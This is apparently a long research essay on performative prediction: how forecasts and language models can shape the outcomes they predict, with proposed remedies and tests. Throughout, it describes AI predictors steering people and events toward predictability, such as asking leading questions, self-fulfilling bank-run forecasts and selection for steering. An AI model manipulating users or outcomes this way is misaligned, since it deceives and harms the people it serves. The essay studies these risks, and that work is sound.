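The stable forecast matches the coin's probability once the forecast is published, but the optimal one overstates the coin's bias, because doing so pushes the coin further from even and makes it easier to predict. A forecaster can reach the stable forecast by retraining, which means publishing a forecast, collecting the outcomes, fitting a new forecast to them and repeating. Starting at 60%, the forecasts move to 62.5%, then 63.1%, and approach 63.3%. Each round treats the outcomes as fixed, as teacher forcing does with text, so retraining never favours a forecast for making the coin more predictable.

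A stable forecast, one that retraining no longer changes, isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the forecast with the highest loss, once each forecast's effects are taken into account. Researchers have often looked instead for the forecast with the lowest such loss. According to a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms whose models do well on the data they bring about. By that standard, steering events toward outcomes that are easier to predict counts as success. Checking the forecasts against events may not reveal the steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while no efficient test can tell its predictions from the true outcomes.

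Sometimes people's responses to a forecast would make any of several different forecasts accurate. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built to predict whatever people ask it. Its characters worry that a question may have several self-fulfilling answers, and that a machine trained only for accuracy would have to settle on one somehow. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a case in which a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published.

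Under the logarithmic score, the forecasts of 10% and 90% both average −0.325, and 60% averages −0.673. The 60% forecast scores worst because it leaves the outcome most uncertain, but the score is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. None of the three forecasts is optimal. By the same formula, announcing a 97% chance of a run produces a chance of about 94% and an average score of −0.252, whereas no forecast below 10% does better than about −0.301. A forecaster who took her influence fully into account would therefore help to bring the bank down. Retraining would give honest forecasts, but it would reach 10% from any starting point below 60% and 90% from any above it, so the bank's fate would depend on where the training began.

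The characters in Demski's story also consider that the machine might work like a prediction market, with many small predictors betting against one another. A predictor can profit by causing the event it has bet on, and profits most if the others thought the event unlikely. The predictors would therefore have an incentive to cause surprises. The likelihood-gain reward similarly favors surprising text when the model writes the text itself and first drafts random letters in its thought.

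Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a scoring rule under which the optimal forecast would also be honest. When there are only two outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, they can bring the optimal forecast as close to honesty as they like, but the penalties for error become very uneven. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by up to half a point, and the designer wants the forecast to be within 0.7 points of the truth. Under their rule, a small error near 67% is then penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained this way might hardly learn to predict near 50%. They prove that any rule that achieves such accuracy has this kind of imbalance. Their rule also still gives one extreme self-fulfilling forecast a better expected score than the others.

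With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. A user's next message can take far more than three forms, so a better scoring rule alone won't make an assistant's predictions honest.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to score only forecasts that could not have influenced anything. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, a system that answers questions about the future. Most of the time, people read its answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, a random device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits for the event and scores the answer against it. Since nobody reads the answers that earn reward, the oracle gains nothing by wording them to influence people. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

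A test of this idea used a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company made its basic profit. If investors saw the forecast, it made 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the trained network predicted 6, but the company made 7.8 when that forecast was published. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling, because publishing it would have led the company to make 10.5.

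The design has other drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. A program must be able to check the answers without human help, and the program must be safe from manipulation. If the device hides an answer, people also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then be predicting the effects of the second one's answer.

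We want a warning to predict what will happen if nobody acts on it. In an appendix, Viteri and colleagues propose training an AI to send messages that help a person predict the pictures from a camera guarding a diamond. Suppose the AI warns that a thief will come through the skylight, and the person bolts it. The camera then shows an empty room, so the warning has made the pictures harder to predict and scores badly. A counterfactual oracle would get full credit for the warning, but only if the person hadn't seen it and the thief had got in. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want predictions of risks to lead people to prevent them, and describes a version of the oracle whose answers are hidden only within the world model it uses for planning. People then don't have to miss real warnings, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on that model.

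The method does little for an assistant in conversation. Hiding its message from the user would teach it to predict what people write when nobody has answered them. The assistant's private prediction was already harmless because the user never sees it. The message influences the user, but the assistant has to send it to be useful.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. An assistant could likewise choose its questions from an approved list. That would rule out obviously leading questions, but a reward for predicting the reply would still favour the approved question whose reply was easiest to predict.

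### Advice that steers decisions

People often ask for predictions to help them decide what to do, which gives the predictor influence over the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% reduces their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients would be expected to die instead of 20%.

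The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, before choosing between the options. But the predictor can then sometimes score better by giving a false forecast for one option, so that the hospital chooses the other. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker wants a certain result and has two possible actions. The first produces the result half the time, and the second a quarter of the time. An honest adviser leads her to the first action and has an average log score of −0.693. An adviser who says that the first action works only 20% of the time leads her to the second, and averages −0.562. The false forecast doesn't lower the adviser's score because only the forecast for the action she takes is tested.

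Hudson trained small networks to advise a simulated decision-maker who had eight possible actions. The training update accounted for how the networks' forecasts affected her choice. The networks became very accurate about whichever action she took, because they influenced her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point her results stopped improving. A reward for accuracy alone taught the networks to steer the decision-maker towards predictable outcomes, though this was a toy problem where Hudson had deliberately included their influence in the training update.

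Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each by how far it beats the others. If one of them steers the decision-maker to a more predictable action, its rivals find that action easier to predict too, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between actions, in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes her preferred action and the predictors forecast its outcome honestly. In the experiment, this reward steadily improved both accuracy over all the actions and the quality of her decisions. It also corrected networks that had already learned to steer. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it worked faster than removing the influence from the update.

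The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same things. If one has private information, it can gain by steering towards outcomes where that information is useful, like the host who tosses his coins before the party and keeps the results secret. So in a conversation, the rival must know which question the assistant asked and anything the assistant privately knows about the reply. Running a second predictor also adds to the compute needed for training.

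### Steering without looking ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learner avoids steering if its update rewards each output only for its immediate result. Such a learner might seem safe because the benefits of steering come later. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. The paper calls an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the learner doesn't learn to act on it, even with ample capacity and training. Its concern is that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can lead the learner to act on a hidden incentive.

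In the first of their two tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. On any single step, it does best by predicting zero for both. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both has an average loss of 2. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its loss on that number from 1 to about 1.25 but has no loss on the first, so its total loss is lower.

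The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward counted and the agent should defect.

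Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests. They almost never steered, because each update pulled them back towards whatever was best for that step. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained this way often failed both tests, because they were more likely to contain a learner that happened to steer. Short intervals also made failure more common, because they gave selection more chances to act.

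The individual learners' goal had not changed, but those that had improved their own surroundings scored better when they were compared, so selection copied them. Something similar could happen if a company tried several versions of an assistant on different groups of users and kept the one that best predicted its users' messages. Choosing between versions this way could reward steering users toward more predictable messages, even if no training update had.

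Steering appeared even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for an early sacrifice to bring a later reward. The researchers suggest that selection can also exploit a correlation. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is probably in the better row of the table. To check this, they tested Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with no population and a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. When it mostly defected, defecting earned −0.5 nearly every time, and its estimated value soon fell. When it mostly cooperated, cooperating earned 0 nearly every time, and the agent tried defecting too rarely to learn that it would have brought a higher immediate reward. A learner can therefore keep up a habit that improves its surroundings without planning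 or being rewarded for later effects.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that arrives next instead of its own. In both tests, swapping brought steering close to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

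Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a news service predicted which type of article each visitor would click on and displayed that type at the top. Seeing an article at the top increased a visitor's interest in its subject, and visitors who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Some change in the audience was therefore inevitable, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of visitor. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and people's interests more. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors can discover the advantage of changing their audience. If so, good behaviour in a weak model is little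 evidence that a stronger one trained in the same way will behave well.

Swapping would also be awkward for a conversational assistant, because each conversation would have to pass to a different candidate model after every message, and developers could no longer judge a candidate by how it handled a whole conversation. Passing the conversation between copies of one model wouldn't prevent selection for steering, because the model's overall score would include the benefits its copies gave one another.

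### Agents that predict what happens next

In 2026, researchers began to reward language-model agents directly for predicting the results of their actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this for household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, and for customer service in τ² Bench, where another language model plays the customer. The training works as follows:

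1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the program records each action and the observation that followed it. In customer service, the observation can be the customer's reply.
2. The program discards 90% of the examples that a separately trained model can already predict reliably.
3. The agent reads the history and the recorded action, reasons about what will happen, and writes down the observation it expects.
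4. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real observation, as measured by another network, and 0 otherwise.

Although the agent's actions affect what it observes, this reward doesn't encourage it to steer those observations. The agent has already acted when the program scores its prediction, and the update reinforces only the reasoning and the prediction. All the predictions in a group are about the same recorded observation, so the text they are scored against is fixed. Training also discards easy examples, so predictable observations make up little of it, though the agent isn't penalized for producing them.

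The training made the agents better at acting as well as predicting. Average success rose from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ² Bench, although this stage did not reward completing tasks. Further training on task success raised the averages to 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for agents trained only on task success. Supervised training on the same observations, without reasoning, reduced success on ALFWorld to 2.8%.

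*AlignUSER* (2026) trains a model to imitate shoppers so that developers can test recommendation systems on it. The model first learns to predict the next web page through supervised training on stored records. It may learn, for example, that an empty search leads to a page with no results. If training also rewarded the model's actions for how well it predicted the next page, submitting empty searches would be among its best options. This would be a case of the dark room problem, in which an agent reduces its prediction errors by seeking situations where little happens.

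An agent doesn't always need accurate predictions, even when it can't influence what it predicts. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that predicting whole observations wastes effort on details that don't affect the agent's next action. Its alternative, agent-authored world modelling, focuses on the changes that matter for choosing an action, and raised success rates by up to 6.3 and 6.2 percentage points in two environments. A developer who let an agent choose its own prediction targets and rewarded it for accuracy would have to make sure it didn't choose easy ones.

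None of these experiments tests whether agents come to prefer predictable states or predictable replies. The reported gains are in task success, which could rise even if an agent became slightly more likely to ask customers leading questions. The best direct evidence that rewarding predictability can change how an agent acts on its environment still comes from game-playing agents, such as those trained with SMiRL, that were rewarded for their actions.

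These methods suggest a more practical remedy, rewarding prediction and action separately. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues for training a model only to predict, and letting conventional software decide when to consult it and how to use the results. The author hopes that such a predictor would have no goals beyond its next prediction. But the argument assumes perfectly calibrated predictions and sets aside cases in which the predictor could choose between several self-fulfilling ones, as in the bank run. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to act in ways that make prediction easier, but it doesn't determine which self-fulfilling prediction the system will make.

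It also means that developers need another reward for the actions. Rewarding prediction was appealing partly because it avoided this need, since rewards for task success arrive only at the end of a task and take experts considerable work to design. The new reward may itself encourage steering. An assistant rewarded for closing complaints quickly might well learn to ask leading questions, whether or not it predicted the answers.

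The dialogue version of Markovian training could make this separation by having the model write its predictive thoughts after it replies. The model first writes one thought, sends a reply based on it, and gets a reward for how helpful the reply was. It then writes several more thoughts predicting the user's next message, and the program compares them with one another once the message arrives. These thoughts can't affect the message, because the reply has already gone, so the reward can favour them only for predicting it better. The program must then delete them, because the thought is the model's memory in Markovian training, and a predictive thought left there could shape the next reply and make the conversation easier to predict. The model must therefore work out again, in its next thought, anything useful it had understood about the user.

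## Could a model trained only on fixed text still learn to steer?

Training on fixed text can't reward a model for making that text easier to predict. After training, though, people ask the model for forecasts and act on them, and the model continues long passages of its own writing. Its output then has consequences that it never had in training, and researchers disagree about how a model would behave.

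### Looking ahead without changing what comes

One view is that training a model to predict fixed text makes it look ahead but ignore its own influence. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of calling a model short-sighted. The model might not consider the future at all, it might do all its computation only to predict the next token, or it might ignore the effects of its own output.

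Language models aren't short-sighted in the first sense, because working out how an opponent would answer helps them predict the next move in a recorded chess game. They aren't short-sighted in the second sense either, because the network can reuse earlier computations at later positions, and training adjusts those computations to help predict later tokens. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, janus and others blocked this adjustment in networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking it did little harm to the smallest network and more to the larger ones, but janus gives no figures and warns against relying on the result.

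According to janus's post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, training on human text does make models short-sighted in the third sense, which the post calls consequence-blindness. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the difference with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Suppose one part of a model has to write the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part then has to write the eleventh, 89. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which includes the ninth number, 34, so that the second part only has to add 34 and 55. But in training the second part reads the 55 in the document, not what the first part wrote, so the extra digits don't help it and make the first prediction worse. The two parts can share internal work, but training doesn't reward either of them for altering the text.

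### Forecasters with identical records

Training that doesn't reward steering doesn't necessarily discourage it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that the training data contain no cases where the model's prediction affected the outcome, nor any where it should have affected the outcome but didn't. Training therefore rewards neither accounting for this influence nor ignoring it.

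The coin whose bias depends on the published forecast shows why. Its three forecasters said 60%, 63.3% and 70% because they treated their own influence differently. If nobody had published any forecasts during training, the coin would have landed heads 60% of the time and all three would have said 60% every time, so training couldn't have favored one over another.

Hubinger and colleagues think a model might well learn to consider its influence, since its training text includes people reasoning about the effects of forecasts. If it also aimed to be accurate, even on just one forecast at a time, it would have a reason to steer. In their example, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, investors sell, and the market falls. Investors as a group would prefer a rise, but each one who reads the forecast does better by selling. The researchers worry that such a model would "manipulate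 the world towards predictability", and note that dead people are easier to predict than live ones. People would refuse to act on a forecast that led to an obvious disaster, so the model would have to look for predictable futures that seemed good to its readers, who may be poor judges of complicated, distant futures.

This argument depends on the model aiming for accuracy, which Hubinger and colleagues call plausible but don't assume. Training that favours good scores doesn't necessarily produce a model that aims for them. The model might simply write what its training documents would have contained. The argument shows that good predictions on an archive can't rule out steering, but gives little reason to think steering is likely.

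One proposed remedy is to ask the model only about the period between its last training document and its own creation, which its answers can't affect. Another is to ask it about a world where nobody reads its forecasts. But developers can only give the model evidence about such a world. If the evidence suggests that everyone ignored a powerful forecasting system, the model may infer that something unusual has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control.

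Hubinger and colleagues also propose a test. Researchers tell a model that they will do whatever it says, and ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but say they will ignore the answer. If the model names simpler experiments in the first case, it may be choosing events it can predict. It may just be giving practical advice, though, so the test would work better if the experiments were equally easy to run and differed only in how predictable their results were.

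*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* suggests giving language models the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. If researchers explain the goal in a prompt and the model cooperates, giving up reward now to gain more later, it may only be imitating the many people in its training text who plan ahead. A commenter suggests using an invented language so that the model can't simply imitate that text. The post instead recommends training the model briefly on the game with immediate rewards only, and says that cooperation after that would be fairly strong evidence that the model was malign. That conclusion seems too strong, because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments a simple Q-learner with no pretraining also kept cooperating in three of five runs. Researchers would need to give an untrained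 network the same training and see whether it cooperated less.

### A slow loop from action to perception

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) start from active inference, the version of predictive processing in which a creature both perceives and acts to reduce its prediction error. They argue that language models already act, because their words end up on web pages, in other software and in plans that people carry out, and influence how people think about a subject. But the models mostly lack a way to perceive the results. A person who moves her hand sees the result at once, whereas a developer may train a new model on fresh text only about once a year.

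The researchers foresee three ways in which this loop could close, each tighter than the one before:

1. A model's published text enters the training data of its successor.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

They predict that as the loop tightens, models will become more self-aware and learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more like agents.

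Closing the loop would let a model influence its future training data, but it wouldn't by itself reinforce the outputs that made those data predictable. Active inference assumes that prediction error governs action. Ordinary language-model training, like the forecaster's retraining, treats outcomes as given and uses the error only to improve predictions. The prediction by Kulveit and colleagues therefore needs a further step. Developers could reward actions that make outcomes more predictable, or keep whichever version of the model predicts best, or the model could generalise from prediction to action on its own.

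A model that steered on purpose would also have to recognise its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about AI and then complete a line naming the author, which it filled in as "an AI writer". When the line came before the article, it named "Sophia". The model may have recognised the text as AI-written, but it had also been trained further after pretraining, which could have biased it towards that answer. janus reports that larger models often recognise text as their own because the text drifts away from human writing. Commenters asked for a reproducible demonstration, and one later asked for an update.

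### How predictable is a model's own writing?

If pretraining taught models to steer towards text that is easy to predict, their writing should become more predictable to them as it goes on. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that it becomes less predictable. They gave models with up to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, and let them write up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average surprisal rose as their own text went on, whereas it stayed level or fell slightly on human text.

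The researchers attribute this to the model occasionally writing a rare word, which puts it in an unfamiliar context where its next predictions are less certain. Larger models did little better on articles and stories. At one typical rate of improvement, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. These results are good evidence against a strong pull towards dull text, although the drift could hide a weak one. We can infer little from them about how a model would behave when people act on its forecasts.

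A model's low surprisal on human text doesn't determine how predictable its own text will be. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the entropy of a model's long passages can differ greatly from that of real ones, even when its prediction error on real text is very small.

Cao and colleagues also describe a correction for the drift that looks much like steering. It gives each possible next word a new score, which is then turned back into a probability:

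score = (1 + α) × log p(word) − α × entropy of the text that would follow

In the earlier example, the model was about to write "but" with a probability of 80%, followed by text with an entropy of 10 nats, or "so" with a probability of 20%, followed by text with an entropy of 1 nat. If α is 0.1, the probability of "so" rises to about 35%. The procedure chooses α so that the model predicts human text as well as possible. The researchers prove that, if another network can estimate the later entropy accurately, the corrected model predicts human text at least as well as before, and its own text becomes about as predictable to it as human text is.

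Training on fixed text can therefore teach a model to favour words with predictable sequels, up to a point. This is probably because human writers often don't choose words that would make the rest of the text hard for the model to predict. Once the model's preference matches that of human writers, strengthening it further makes predictions worse, so this training can't lead to a dark room. Cao and colleagues consider the procedure too resource-intensive to use, and they don't show that networks learn anything like it unaided.

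By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions lowers the entropy of its text and worsens its prediction of human text. In the largest models, the entropy ends up too low. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) examined 100 answers that a model trained on human feedback gave to a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript. Nearly all of them shared the same long passages, word for word and in the same order. The paper suggests that these passages serve as scaffolding, and that acting well may require a model to reduce its long-term uncertainty.

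*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the narrowing by a branching factor, which resembles perplexity but uses the entropy of the model's own text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports that training models to be helpful narrows their choices sharply from the start of a response, and that a chain of thought extends the effect to later text. But developers had rewarded many of these models for whole responses, so we can't tell from their behaviour what a model would learn from fixed text alone. A model might also repeat a format because people liked it, whether or not it made the rest of the response easier to predict.

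### Planning a rhyme

To steer deliberately, a model would have to choose words for the sake of what comes later. Researchers have looked for such planning in rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, where a model picks the rhyme in advance and writes towards it, from improvising, where it looks for a rhyme only at the last word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

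Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers can turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. In one task, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" if the coming word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the coming word made "an" less likely, and boosting them where a model had failed made it more likely.

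The couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so the model had selected a rhyme early without adapting the rest of the line to it.

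*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate planning. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to read a couplet's coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and these worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the classifiers could also read it at the line break.

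*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a plan as successful if the early words make the planned word more likely. A model can plan well in this sense without steering towards predictable text. Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", human writers put "an accountant" 60% of the time, and otherwise "a" followed by one of four equally common job titles. A model that plans ahead gives "an" a probability of 60%, because it anticipates all five endings in the right proportions. A model that steered would give "an" more than 60%, because the next word is certain after "an" but has an entropy of 1.386 nats after "a". The couplet experiments show whether a model writes towards a chosen word, but not whether it chose that word because it was easy to reach.

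Models can also use predictions to choose actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to commands, which raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%. While repairing a mail server, the model then correctly predicted that changing one setting wouldn't help, because the server would reject the recipient before checking that setting, so it changed a different one. The model used prediction here to complete its task, but the same ability could help a model find commands with predictable results, if it had learned to prefer them.

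### What changes when training rewards thoughts

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies it anyway. The pressure may be stronger when a model must continue from its own output.

Training on predictive thoughts puts a model partly in that position. Ordinary pretraining discards the model's guesses, but a thought stays in the context, and training reinforces it if the model then predicts the following text better. In Oesterheld's example, a thought containing the ninth Fibonacci number would be available for the later prediction and earn a reward. So the argument for consequence-blindness doesn't cover thoughts, because training selects them for their consequences. The only consequence that counts, though, is a better score on one passage that they can't change.

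For example, when Viteri and colleagues used Wikipedia text, they observed thoughts that copied the article and stopped exactly where it broke off. The model had learned to choose and arrange its words so that the next ones would be less surprising.

A model trained this way could learn to write whatever helps it predict the text it faces, or to write whatever makes the coming text predictable. On fixed text, both lessons lead to the same thoughts. In a conversation, the first would lead the model to think harder about what the user might say, while the second might lead it to ask a leading question.

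The first lesson seems more likely, because every rewarded thought was about text that already existed, and none earned its reward by influencing a person. The habit may also stay within the thoughts, which the training keeps separate from replies. But the model has already learned a lot from pretraining about how people respond to questions, and this training gives it practice in choosing words for their effect on a later score. None of these studies tests whether that practice carries over to conversation.

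### Would better foresight bring better values?

Viteri and colleagues are more hopeful. In their paper's impact statement, they contrast their method with training on human preferences, which makes an AI more of an extension of human intentions, good or bad. They acknowledge that a model might use extra knowledge to deceive people. But they suggest that better foresight may also give the model better values, by which they mean opinions about how "the collective system can attain better foresight".

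The word "collective" matters because a liar may foresee events better than the people she deceives, but she makes their predictions worse. A model that cared about everyone's foresight would have a reason to tell the truth, keep its promises and share what it knew. The hope is also partly true by definition, since a system that foresees more should know more about which actions improve foresight. That would make it better at pursuing foresight, but it wouldn't show that foresight should come before everything else people care about.

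The dark room is the obvious objection. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system without preferences would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Like Friston, he thinks people do otherwise because evolution gave them fixed expectations, such as one about body temperature. If so, a person's values depend on something besides foresight. A group could also improve its collective foresight by becoming smaller, quieter and more uniform, even if everyone in it were perfectly honest.

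A defender could answer that foresight should mean how much better one can predict than a naive observer, as a likelihood gain measures. A silent room would then offer almost no foresight, because a naive observer could predict it too. But suppose a town assigns each of its 1,000 residents one of 16 activities every day by lottery, publishes the list the night before and makes everyone obey it. Someone without the list faces 2.77 nats of surprisal per resident, and someone with it faces none. The residents would have excellent foresight about a varied future, even though none of them could choose how to spend the day.
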